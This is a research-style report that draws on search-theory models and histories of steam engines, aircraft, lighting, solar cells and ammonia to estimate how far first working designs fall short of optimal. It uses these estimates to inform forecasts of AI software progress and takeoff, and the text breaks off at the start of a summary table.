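# How far from optimal are the first working designs of a new technology?

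## What "far from optimal" means and how it is measured

The first working design of a technology is the earliest version that performs its intended function, whether or not it is useful. Such designs tend to be poor. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic took a day to carry a message about as long as two tweets, and failed completely after three weeks. The first steamship to make the crossing was slower than a fast sailing ship. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) collects these cases for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for hints about AI. Korzekwa noticed that rapid improvement often follows the poor start. Before 1945, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years. After the first laser, in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than fifteen years. Korzekwa offers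 these patterns as impressions from case studies, and gives roughly even odds that at least one of the four patterns in the essay is mostly wrong.

People who forecast AI care about this because the first AI system able to do the work of a human researcher will also be a first working design. If it is crude, better software alone may be enough to produce much better systems on the same chips. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that if the feedback between better AI and faster AI research is strong enough, AI systems that automate AI research could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months, with no new computing power.

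That argument combines two claims, that much remains to be gained and that the gain will arrive within months. The first does not imply the second. Early engines were also far from optimal, and engineers took more than two centuries to close most of the gap.

### Three quantities

Suppose a pump engine turns 0.5% of its fuel's energy into work. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the best engine 250 years later reaches 40%, and that no practical engine will ever exceed 60%.

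The gain from the first version to the best so far is 80-fold, a little under two orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so 3 OOMs is a factor of 1,000). The gap from the best so far to the effective limit is only 1.5-fold. The effective limit is the best performance anyone could ever reach in practice, which may be well below the limit set by physics. The third measure is the speed of improvement, and an 80-fold gain in 250 years means that efficiency doubled about every 40 years on average. If engineers had made the same gain in ten years, efficiency would have doubled every 19 months, but the total gain and the remaining gap would be the same.

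The first engine in this example fell 120-fold short of its effective limit, but nobody at the time could have known that. Historical records contain the gain so far and the time it took, but almost never the effective limit, which someone has to estimate. The gain so far is therefore a lower bound on how far the first design was from optimal. This bound is close for a mature technology like the engine, but may be very loose for one that is still improving fast.

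### Why the choice of measure decides the answer

A thermal efficiency of 0.5% can rise at most 200-fold, because it cannot pass 100%, so it can never improve by three orders of magnitude. The cost of pumping a ton of water has no limit that close, and it can keep falling through cheaper iron, bigger engines and fewer attendants long after fuel efficiency has levelled off. The size of an improvement also depends on how the same readings are expressed. Going from 0.5% to 40% efficiency multiplies the useful work from a given amount of fuel by 80, but it reduces the wasted share of the fuel from 99.5% to 60%, a factor of about 1.7.

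Computing has both kinds of measure, since operations per joule has a physical limit and dollars per operation has no fixed one. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts present chips at about 10^13 operations per joule. Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information, would permit roughly 3 × 10^19, about 6.5 orders of magnitude more.

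Two researchers at OpenAI ran into the same problem with AI models. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) looked at what it took to train an image classifier to the accuracy of a model called ResNet-50. The number of arithmetic operations required fell 10-fold in about four years, while entrants in a public competition cut the dollar cost 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, in less than a year. The dollar cost fell much further because it also reflects cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip. Accuracy is itself hard to compare near its upper limit of 100%, because equal gains in percentage points can mean very different reductions in error. Going from 89% to 94% and going from 94.99% to 99.99% are both gains of five points, but the first cuts errors by a little under half and the second by a factor of about 500.

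A figure like "a thousandfold" therefore means little until one knows what was measured. If an engine's thermal efficiency is compared with the cost of training an AI model, the engine will look closer to finished only because its efficiency could never have improved more than 200-fold, while the training cost had no such limit.

### Training compute and effective compute

Most measurements in AI start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Software progress is improvement from better algorithms, data and training methods, rather than from more or better chips. Researchers measure it as a compute efficiency gain, the factor by which better software cuts the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that factor.

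Hernandez and Brown report that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Over the same years, better software cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two gives 7.5 million. By this estimate, matching the largest models of 2018 with 2012 methods would have taken 7.5 million times the compute of the largest 2012 run.

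Hernandez and Brown call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper. The 25 comes from image classifiers reaching an old level of accuracy, while the 300,000 comes from the largest runs of the day, including systems for playing Go and processing language. The estimate is speculative because multiplying the two figures assumes that a saving on the old, small task carries over to the new, large ones. They thought 25 was probably too low for the large tasks, since they had seen faster gains in translation and games.

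### Two ways to spend one gain

A developer whose software becomes ten times as efficient can train the same model with a tenth of the compute, or use the same compute to train a better model. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) drew this distinction for training data, calling the two results the access effect and the performance effect. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applied it to spending on compute. This report uses "downward" for reaching the same capability with less compute, and "upward" for reaching greater capability with the same compute.

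For the pump engine the distinction hardly matters. If its efficiency doubles, the mine can burn half the coal or raise twice the water, and one number describes both. AI models are different because the relation between compute and capability is a curve, and new software can change the curve's slope as well as shift it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives an example from experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. To perform as well as the transformer, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A software change like this, whose efficiency gain grows with training compute, is a scale-dependent improvement.

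Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports two totals from the same research for the software changes made between 2017 and 2025. The changes add up to a 21,400-fold gain when compute grows as it did at AI labs, but only a 155-fold gain when compute is held at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the larger gain depended on the labs buying more chips, so it is a poor guide to what software could do on a fixed stock of them.

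Some gains reduce the compute needed to reach an existing capability but don't raise the highest capability anyone can reach. Distillation is an example, because developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which has to exist first. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT for about 3% of its training compute.

Measurements can also understate improvement. Nobody can measure the resources needed for a fixed capability until some system has reached it, so the efficiency gains that made it reachable go unrecorded. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing method, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Comparing AlphaGo with its successors leaves out that gain.

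The two directions also have different limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that there are 6 to 16 OOMs of upward room for better software, starting from the first AI able to automate AI research. It suggests that the downward room could be much smaller, since no software will ever train a human-level system with the compute that GPT-4 uses in a single pass through its network. Other tasks have almost no upward room left. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, and better software can do little for these programs except lower their cost.

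The direction that is easier to measure is less informative about takeoff. Aaron Scher, in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, notes that researchers can calculate downward gains, which he calls catch-up, directly from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring upward gains directly would have required someone in 2012 to train a 2012 design with vastly more compute. Nobody did, so researchers can only extrapolate from smaller runs. There is no simple way to convert one measure into the other. Distillation and the knowledge that something is possible speed up catch-up, but if extra compute improves frontier models very little, upward gains there could be larger than the catch-up figures.

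### Overhang, discontinuity and takeoff

A hardware overhang occurs when enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time someone builds the first one. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* contrasts this with software that arrives early, while computers are still expensive, so that the first powerful systems stay rare. A software overhang is the efficiency that better software could add on the same hardware once a first system works. This gain corresponds to the 120-fold shortfall of the first pump engine.

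Zach Stein-Perlman asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got several different answers. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, he advised people to define the term or stop using it. One commenter there proposed a concept close to a software overhang, and first defined it as the gap between the compute used to build the first human-level AI and the compute a better design would need. The commenter then corrected this to the gap in intelligence at the same compute, which measures the upward direction instead of the downward one.

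A discontinuity is a jump on a performance measure, sized by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Suppose engine efficiency had been rising by 0.1 percentage points a year, and then went from 3% to 8% in five years. That is 50 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 45 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts anything from 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything above as large. The jump in the example multiplies efficiency by less than three, and equals so many years of progress only because earlier progress was slow. Steady progress with a short doubling time can produce a far bigger gain without registering as a discontinuity.

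Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Some writers date its start earlier, to when AI first noticeably speeds up AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes an AI tool doing 1% of the work of making its successor, a later one doing 5% or 50%, and eventually one doing all of it. If better software alone accelerates this process, while the stock of chips stays fixed, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

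Whether software progress accelerates depends on the returns to software R&D, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest models, where AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last if *r* is above 1, and later if it is below. A software overhang of many orders of magnitude would take a long time to use up if *r* is low.

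### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models of search can explain why a first working design should be poor, but they don't estimate how poor it will be for any particular technology. Long records for engines, aircraft, lamps and solar cells show how much each improved and how long that took, though often on measures that have a limit. Surveys of many technologies show that sudden jumps occur, but are less reliable evidence of how often. AI Impacts, for example, picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and treats its count as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are.

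Running old and new algorithms on the same computer cleanly separates the effects of software from those of hardware, for problems where one can say exactly when the program has finished. Controlled training experiments make a similar separation for machine learning, but so far on models much smaller than the largest. Data on released AI models and their prices cover the systems people use, but developers often don't disclose their training compute, and the estimates of software progress that Epoch AI gathered range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error margins.

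Those measures cover past improvement. Estimates of the room still left mainly use two reference points: the human brain, which may learn with far less computation than AI models need, and the limits set by physics. Forethought used the brain for its range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, and says that the part of the estimate beyond human learning involves a fair amount of guesswork.

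## Why search models predict poor first versions

Economists and engineers have looked for a general reason why first versions are poor, which a slow telegraph cable and a slow steamship cannot provide on their own. They treat improvement as a search in which someone tries a design, keeps it if it beats the current one, and tries again. The first design is therefore the only one kept without having beaten another.

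### Keeping the best of many random draws

*Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) assumes a fixed population of possible ways to make something, each with its own cost. In its model, a manufacturer tries them at random and always uses the cheapest found so far.

Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that one draw costs more than *x* is 1 − *x*, so the chance that all of *n* draws cost more than *x* is (1 − *x*)^*n*. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives an expected cost of 1/(*n* + 1) for the best draw. The first design therefore costs 0.5 on average. The best of 9 averages 0.1 and the best of 99 averages 0.01, so 98 further trials reduce the expected cost by a factor of 50.

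Most of those trials fail to improve the design. When the current design costs *c*, a new draw beats it with probability *c*, and one that beats it costs *c*/2 on average. A typical success halves the cost but also doubles the expected wait for the next success. Returns diminish because a better design is harder to beat, even though the manufacturer searches as hard and as well as before.

Part of this result holds for any continuous distribution of designs. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows that after *K* draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/*K*. A hundred draws will produce about five records, counting the first draw, and ten thousand will produce only about ten. Progress therefore comes irregularly, with longer and longer waits between improvements.

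The size of the steps depends on the distribution, particularly on how common designs are near the minimum cost. Suppose the share of designs that cost less than *x* is *x*^γ. A higher γ means that cheap designs are rarer, and γ = 1 is the even spread. For large *n*, the expected cost of the best draw falls in proportion to *n*^(−1/γ). If γ is 3, one design in a million costs less than 0.01, compared with one in a hundred for the even spread. The first draw then averages 0.75 and the best of 99 averages about 0.19, so the 98 trials after the first reduce the expected cost about four-fold, compared with 50-fold for the even spread.

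### When parts depend on one another

Engineers usually change part of a design rather than replace the whole, and the change often affects other parts. *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation* (Auerswald and colleagues, 2000) simulated production as a recipe of many steps that interact in this way. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) simplified the recipe model enough to solve it with algebra.

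In their version, each trial picks one component at random and draws new costs for it and for the components that depend on it, *d* components in all. The designer accepts all the changes if they lower the group's total cost and rejects them all otherwise.

A simple example is a design with three parts, each of which now costs 0.1 and could cost anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. If the parts are independent, a trial on one of them succeeds with probability 0.1. If every change redraws all three, a trial succeeds only when the new costs add up to less than 0.3, which has a probability of 0.3³/6, or about 1 in 222. Once the cost of every part has fallen by half, the chance of success halves to 1 in 20 for independent parts but drops eight-fold, to about 1 in 1,800, for linked parts. Linked parts are harder to improve because, as Clancy explains in *How useful are learning curves,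 really?*, a change that repairs one bad part will probably spoil some of the good parts connected to it.

McNerney and colleagues find that after many trials, *t*, cost falls in proportion to *t*^(−α), where α = 1/(γ*d*). The total number of parts doesn't enter this exponent, though a design with more parts takes longer to settle into the pattern. With γ = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Components redrawn per trial (*d*) | Cost after a doubling of trials, as a share of the cost before | Increase in total trials for a tenfold cost reduction |
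|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10-fold |
| 2 | 71% | 100-fold |
| 3 | 79% | 1,000-fold |
| 4 | 84% | 10,000-fold |

In most real designs, some parts have more connections than others. A part can improve through any change that affects it, so how fast it improves depends on the smallest linked group that includes it. The part whose smallest group is largest improves most slowly and eventually limits how fast the whole design improves. The size of that group, *d**, replaces *d* in the formula. In one simulated design with seven parts, the slowest part could change only in a group of four, while the next slowest could change in a group of two. The slowest part came to make up most of the cost, and the total then fell in rare, large steps.

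One part of the cost of wind power behaves like such a bottleneck. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, find that turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades of data. They forecast that wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and level off near $35. Their data do not show whether dependence between parts has kept the non-turbine costs from falling.

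Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the prediction more directly on 27 technologies whose performance improved by between 3% and 65% a year. They counted how often patents used six keywords that tend to mark conflicts between parts. Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for a little under a third of the variation in rates. The test supports the direction of the effect but not the exact formula, since word counts are a crude measure of *d* and nobody has an independent measure of γ.

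### The experience curve

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by the same fraction each time the total number built doubled. This relation between cost and cumulative production is called the experience curve, or Wright's law. Researchers have since fitted it to many products. McNerney and colleagues give 80% as a typical figure, meaning the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th. At that rate, cumulative output must grow about 8.6 times to halve the cost, and nearly 1,300 times to cut it to a tenth.

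The search models produce a curve of the same shape as Wright's, and when γ*d* is 3 they produce almost exactly the 80% figure. But their curve depends on the number of trials, while Wright used the number of aeroplanes built. The number of aeroplanes is a good substitute only if each one gives the factory about the same number of chances to try something new. Research spending or time might measure the number of trials better.

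The match is also weaker evidence for search than it looks, because different processes produce the same curve. Clancy imagines an industry where costs fall 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to production. If each 20% price cut doubles demand, cumulative output also doubles every two years, and a graph of cost against cumulative output shows a perfect 80% experience curve even though experience did nothing to lower costs.

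The Second World War allowed a better test, because American weapons orders depended more on the battlefield than on price, and production rose and fell abruptly. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses these changes in production to separate the effect of experience from that of time. It attributes about half of the fall in costs to each, with large differences between products.

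Even where experience lowers costs, the cause may not be a search for better designs. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, models a learner who meets situations at random and masters them one by one. If the frequencies of the situations follow a power law, the error rate does too, because the situations still to be learned are the rare ones. Novikov concludes that we cannot infer the mechanism behind a learning curve from its shape. The paper extends this to neural scaling laws, which relate an AI model's error to its size, data and training compute. A scaling law describes how one design's performance changes with more resources, so it doesn't measure progress in finding better designs.

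Atouife and Jenkins (2026) point out in *The structure of technological learning* that nuclear reactors have become more expensive globally, though South Korea reduced its costs. A model in which the designer always keeps the cheapest version cannot produce a rising cost, so something outside the search, such as stricter requirements, must have changed. Clancy adds that technologies whose costs never fell tend to be forgotten, which makes falling costs look more common than they are.

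The curve has a more basic limitation for studying first working designs, because it starts with the first unit produced and leaves out any improvements engineers made before then. Lafond and colleagues cite research by Funk and Magee that found significant progress in this pre-commercial period.

### What the models predict about a first version

If the models are right, the first working design is typical of all the designs that work, and a typical working design is usually much worse than the best. The earliest trials bring the largest absolute gains. Each further halving of cost then takes more trials than the last, twice as many if γ*d* is 1 and eight times as many if it is 3.

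The returns to software R&D, *r*, can still exceed 1 despite these diminishing returns. If the number of trials is proportional to research effort, *r* equals α in the cost formula. An α of one-third would then make *r* one-third. But γ can be less than 1 when cheap designs are plentiful, and for a design without linked parts, a γ of 0.5 gives an *r* of 2. The theory allows values on either side of 1, so *r* for AI has to be estimated from data.

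The models also relate cost to the number of trials, not to time. With γ*d* at 3, cost falls by about 21% a year if the total number of trials doubles every year, and by about 21% a decade if it doubles every decade. Progress can therefore start slowly even if each trial brings a large gain. Brian Potter's book *The Origins of Efficiency* (2025) describes new production methods as improving slowly at first, then rapidly once a dominant design attracts many tinkerers, and slowly again at the end. The middle period can be fast even if each trial brings less, because many more people are trying things. Jovanovic (1995) describes a common learning equation in which one constant sets the final efficiency relative to the initial one, and another sets the speed of the approach.

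The models also cannot locate the effective limit. Muth's theory implies that cost reduction eventually stops, but where it stops depends on the costs assumed for the population of possible designs. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten draws averages 0.09. If they are spread evenly between 0.01 and 1, it averages 0.10, a difference that irregular progress would easily hide. After 9,999 draws the averages are 0.0001 and 0.0101, so the total gain differs about a hundredfold. First versions are far from optimal only where possible designs differ widely. If costs lay between 0.4 and 1, for example, the first design would average 0.7, and searching could not halve that cost.

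### Searching with a theory

These predictions assume that designers search blindly. McNerney and colleagues concede that "an intelligent designer should be able to do better" by using science and the record of earlier designs. How much better depends on how much the designer can work out from theory.

Prior knowledge may only rule out bad designs in advance. Suppose designs are spread evenly from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). If engineers could discard the worst nine-tenths without trying them, the first draw would average 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the best of 99 would average 0.001 instead of 0.01. The first version would be ten times better, but the next 98 trials would still bring a 50-fold gain. Similarly, *Science as a map in technological search* (Fleming and Sorenson, 2004) argues that science leads inventors more directly to useful combinations and spares them fruitless paths. This knowledge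 should help most where parts depend heavily on one another, because blind trials fail most often there.

Knowledge may also grow during the search. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) treats applied research as a search within a given distribution and basic research as a way to shift that distribution. The gain from applied research depends on how far current practice lags behind basic knowledge, so a discovery in basic research can create new room for improvement in a technology that had seemed nearly finished.

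The predictions change most if designers can use a theory to tell which way to move from the current design. Suppose that with such a theory, one trial in ten succeeds and each success cuts the cost by 10%, however good the design already is. Each halving of the cost then takes about 66 trials until the design nears its limit. Search produces diminishing returns only if improvements become rarer or smaller as the design gets better.

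Experience suggests that returns to search often fall even when people search intelligently. Clancy describes a study by Levitt, List and Syverson of a car plant's first year after a major redesign. When two components sometimes failed to fit, workers traced the fault to a moulded part and adjusted the chemistry of its plastic. Although they diagnosed the problem rather than trying changes at random, the plant's defect rate still followed an experience curve. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) tried to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant for four decades while research employment grew six-fold. Scientific knowledge grew throughout that period, yet it took more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of improvement. But a national average can hide fields where better theory kept returns from falling.

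## Efficiency gains in engines, aircraft, lamps and solar cells

Some technologies have records that show how far and how fast practice moved from the first design. The steam engine has one of the longest, because mine owners wanted to know how much work their engines got from the coal. They measured an engine's duty, the pounds of water it raised by one foot for each 84-pound bushel of coal. Carr (2011), in *Rediscovering Reciprocating Steam*, converts duty into efficiency using an average energy content for British coal, so a duty of 7 million equals about 1%. The richest British coal holds 30% more energy than this average, so any single percentage may be somewhat too high, but this hardly affects comparisons between engines that burned similar coal.

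### Steam from 0.5% to 25%

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water to condense it. This left a partial vacuum under the piston, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down and worked the pump. The spray also cooled the cylinder, so much of the next charge of steam went into reheating it. Early engines burned 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine*, which draws on the economic historian Robert Allen. Carr's figure for the energy content of coal makes that an efficiency of 0.5%, which is also the starting point in Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000*.

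Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, before Newcomen built his. Carr calculates an efficiency of 0.8% for a Savery pump tested in 1774, no worse than the average Newcomen engine. Newcomen's design won because it was more reliable and could drain much deeper mines, advantages that fuel efficiency does not measure.

Over the next half-century, the people who ran the engines cut coal use to about 30 pounds through small changes. In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton collected figures for fifteen engines near Newcastle. *A treatise on the Cornish pumping engine* (Pole, 1844) gives their average duty as 5.59 million, with a range from 3.22 to 7.44 million, so the best engine did more than twice as well as the worst on the same basic design. Smeaton then built an experimental engine at home and ran 130 tests on it, changing one factor at a time (Masterton, 2024, *Smeaton vs Watt*). The full-size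 engine that followed in 1772 reached 9.45 million, or 1.3%. It worked on the same principle as the earlier engines, with improvements that included better valve timing, piston loading and insulation.

James Watt removed the main waste by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. He patented the idea in 1769 and began selling engines in 1776. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari 2001) gives duties of 18 million for the early engines and 26 million for the mature design, which correspond to efficiencies of 2.6% and 3.7%. Engines in ordinary service did less well, averaging 17 to 20 million according to Pole. Carr calculates 4.7% for an engine that Watt described in 1792, but this is well above what Pole believed to be the best duty recorded in Watt's time.

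The next large gain came from Cornwall, where coal arrived by sea and was expensive. Watt's patent had blocked rival improvements until it expired in 1800. In 1811 a group of Cornish mine managers began publishing monthly reports on the design and duty of each engine, and at about the same time Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine and left others free to copy it. With high-pressure steam, engineers could close the inlet valve early in the stroke and let the steam do more work as it expanded. Pole, whom Nuvolari quotes, found the changes after 1821 so gradual that it was hard to say who had made them. Yet they raised the duty of the best engines from 47 million to over 100 million in just over twenty years. That is an efficiency of 14% by Carr's conversion, or 11% if the coal was of the richest kind.

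Some engineers refused to believe that such duties were possible. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, quotes an 1838 article in which G. H. Palmer argued that they would surpass "the limits Nature has assigned steam to perform". Palmer relied on the theory that heat is a fluid. Anyone who accepted his limit would have concluded that the steam engine could not be improved further, when its efficiency could still rise a great deal.

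The correct limit came from thermodynamics. Technics History's *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* reproduces the engineer Macquorn Rankine's 1854 statement of it. The share of heat that an engine must lose equals the absolute temperature at which it discharges heat divided by the absolute temperature at which it receives it. Newcomen's engine used steam at about 373 kelvin. If its cooling water was at 293 kelvin, it had to lose at least 79% of its heat, so its efficiency could not exceed 21%. By about 1890, triple-expansion engines, which passed the steam through three cylinders in turn, used steam at roughly 457 kelvin, which raised the limit to 36%. They burned 1.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, an efficiency of about 16%.

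Coal use per unit of work had fallen 30-fold since Newcomen's engine. Hotter steam raised the maximum possible efficiency by a factor of only 1.7, and the remaining factor of about 18 came from getting closer to that maximum. Newcomen's engine achieved a fortieth of the maximum efficiency for its steam temperature, and the engine of 1890 achieved a little under half.

Visualizing Energy puts the efficiency of steam engines at 25% by the early twentieth century. This is a 50-fold gain from 0.5% in about 190 years, or a doubling every 34 years on average. The pace was very uneven. Coal use fell by only a third in the first half-century, while the best duty more than doubled in the about ten years between Smeaton's survey and Watt's first engines.

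### Petrol engines and turbines

Later types of engine started out more efficient. Karl Benz's petrol car of 1886 had an efficiency of just under 5%, about ten times Newcomen's, and petrol engines reached about 30% by the 1950s. This was only a six-fold gain, because the builders of the first petrol engines already had precise machine tools and a theory of heat. Gas turbines, which date from the 1930s, passed 40% by the end of the century. The most efficient power plants are now combined-cycle plants, in which the hot exhaust from a gas turbine raises steam for a second turbine. Visualizing Energy puts their efficiency at more than 60%.

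The size of the gain therefore depends on where one technology is considered to end and the next to begin. Efficiency rose 50-fold for steam alone and six-fold for petrol, but more than 120-fold in the three centuries from Newcomen's engine to the combined cycle. It could rise by less than a further factor of 1.7 before reaching 100%, which no real engine can do.

Marchetti (1978), in *Energy Systems*, plotted a similar long-term trend, measuring each machine's efficiency as a share of the thermodynamic maximum for its task. Engines took about 300 years to rise from 1% to 50% of that maximum. Marchetti found the rise so regular that he wrote of an "internal clock" in technology, with little connection to the price of energy. The Cornish record makes that hard to accept. Engineers made the improvements in Cornwall because coal was expensive there, while coal mines with waste fuel to burn kept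 their Newcomen engines for generations. A curve through the best machines of each era can look smooth over three centuries even if progress stalled for decades at a time.

### Flying machines and birds

Aircraft have no upper limit on efficiency as clear as an engine's. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares nine machines and two animals by the mass they move multiplied by the distance, per unit of energy. The Wright Flyer of 1903 averages 0.042 kilogram-metres per joule, and the Boeing 747-400, which entered service in 1989, averages 0.61, a gain of about 15-fold in 86 years. Most of that gain had come by the Second World War, as the P-51 Mustang, a fighter from that war, averages 0.38.

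The wandering albatross averages 2.2, which is 3.6 times the 747's figure and 52 times the Flyer's. AI Impacts calculated each value twice, once with the most favourable inputs and once with the least favourable, for example by using an aircraft's weight at take-off and then at landing. The resulting ranges are wide and have no probability attached. The Flyer's runs from 0.022 to 0.061 and the 747's from 0.39 to 0.83, so the gain between them could be anything from 6-fold to 38-fold. The albatross's advantage over the 747 could be anything from 1.7-fold to 7.7-fold.

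The albatross does not set the limit that aircraft are approaching, because evolution did not select it for this measure alone. An albatross also has to feed, breed and take off from water. It takes energy from the wind as it soars, and AI Impacts did not count that energy as an input, which makes the bird look more efficient than it is. The 747 has to carry hundreds of people at close to the speed of sound.

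Basic mechanics shows that both could be beaten. In steady level flight, the score equals the share of fuel energy converted to thrust, multiplied by the ratio of lift to drag and divided by 9.8, the strength of gravity. The first factor can't exceed 1, but the lift-to-drag ratio has no fixed maximum, and long thin wings raise it. An aircraft that turned 40% of its fuel energy into thrust and had a lift-to-drag ratio of 60, like the best gliders, would score 2.4, though it would be slow and carry very little.

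AI Impacts sees some evidence of a natural band, because all eleven entries fall within two orders of magnitude. However, the sample is small, and the researchers chose it informally. The ranking also changes greatly if mass is left out and only distance per unit of energy is counted. The monarch butterfly is then at least 3,000 times better than the best machine, and the 747 is about 60 times worse than the Wright Flyer because it is so much heavier.

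### Light

The economist William Nordhaus burned 20 pounds of wood and recorded the firelight with a light meter, then did the same with a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), he wanted to test whether official price statistics capture the effect of new products.

HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* lists the efficiency of light sources in lumens per watt, or visible light per unit of power. It gives 0.00235 for an open fire, 0.06 for a sesame-oil lamp, 0.25 for an early gas lamp, 2.6 for an electric filament bulb from 1883, and 68 for a compact fluorescent bulb from 1992. The gain from the fire to the fluorescent bulb is 29,000-fold, but this is partly an artefact, because the figures for fire and oil start from the energy in the fuel and those for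 bulbs start from electricity. If a power station turns a third of its fuel's energy into electricity, the gain falls to about 10,000-fold. An open fire is also a doubtful first design for a lamp, since people lit fires for warmth and cooking too.

The comparison is cleaner when limited to electric lamps. Anderson and Saby report in *The electric lamp* (1979) that a replica of Thomas Edison's first successful lamp of 1879 gave 1.4 lumens per watt. A filament has to be very hot to give off much visible light, and Edison's carbon filament evaporated too quickly if run hotter. The first filaments made of tungsten, which melts at 3,380 °C, gave 7.8 lumens per watt. Filling the bulb with an inert gas then slowed evaporation further, and by 1979 an ordinary 100-watt bulb gave 17.5 lumens per watt. Efficiency had risen 12-fold in a century, but about 80% of the power still left the bulb as invisible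 radiation, mostly heat.

Larger gains required other ways of making light. Fluorescent tubes, in which a gas discharge excites a coating on the glass, reached 80 lumens per watt. Low-pressure sodium lamps reached 183 but gave only yellow light. The theoretical limit is 683 lumens per watt, for a lamp that turns all its power into green light at the wavelength to which the eye is most sensitive. The sodium lamp, the most efficient in 1979, was therefore 130 times as efficient as Edison's, and the limit was almost four times higher still.

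In 2014 the manufacturer Cree reported 303 lumens per watt from a white light-emitting diode (LED) in the laboratory, above the 220 that Anderson and Saby had given as the maximum for white light. This is possible because a lamp can look white without using power to emit the deep reds and blues that the eye barely sees. Later calculations put the maximum at between 250 and 370, depending on what counts as white. Anderson and Saby also judged LEDs neither cheap nor efficient enough for general lighting, but that judgement no longer holds.

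Lighting has improved at very different rates. Nordhaus, as quoted by the American economics institute AIER, credited the Stone Age oil lamp with a tenfold improvement over the open fire, at a rate of 0.0004% a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes well over half a million years. From Edison's lamp to the sodium lamp, the rate was about 5% a year, which gives a tenfold gain every 47 years.

The cost of light fell much further than the efficiency of lamps rose. HumanProgress reports that 1,000 lumen-hours of light cost 5.4 hours of work in 1800 and 0.00012 hours in 1992, a 45,000-fold drop. Over the same period, efficiency rose about 700-fold from the whale-oil candle to the fluorescent bulb. Cheaper energy and higher wages account for much of the difference.

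### Solar cells and ammonia

The silicon solar cell began much closer to its limit. Bell Laboratories' 1954 cell turned about 6% of sunlight into electricity. Silicon can use only photons above a certain energy, and any energy beyond that threshold becomes heat. William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated in 1961 that such losses limit a simple silicon cell to about 30% efficiency, and later work lowered the figure to 29.4%. Laboratory cells have now passed 27%, a gain of about 4.5-fold in seventy years, and can improve by less than a tenth of their current efficiency before reaching the limit.

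The limit applies to one design in ordinary sunlight. Cells that stack several materials, each suited to a different part of the spectrum, have exceeded 47% efficiency under concentrated light. Selenium cells of the 1880s reached 1% at most, so the measured gain is several times larger if the history starts with them.

Ammonia, the basis of most nitrogen fertiliser, is made from nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure. The first commercial plant opened in Germany in 1913 and used roughly 100 gigajoules of energy per tonne. The best plants at the end of the century used about 28, and the minimum for making ammonia from natural gas is about 21. Energy efficiency has therefore improved about 3.6-fold and could improve at most another 1.3-fold. Part of the gain came from replacing coke with natural gas, a better source of hydrogen, rather than from better synthesis.

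### First and best values compared

| Technology and measure | First value | Best value | Gain | Average doubling time | Limit |
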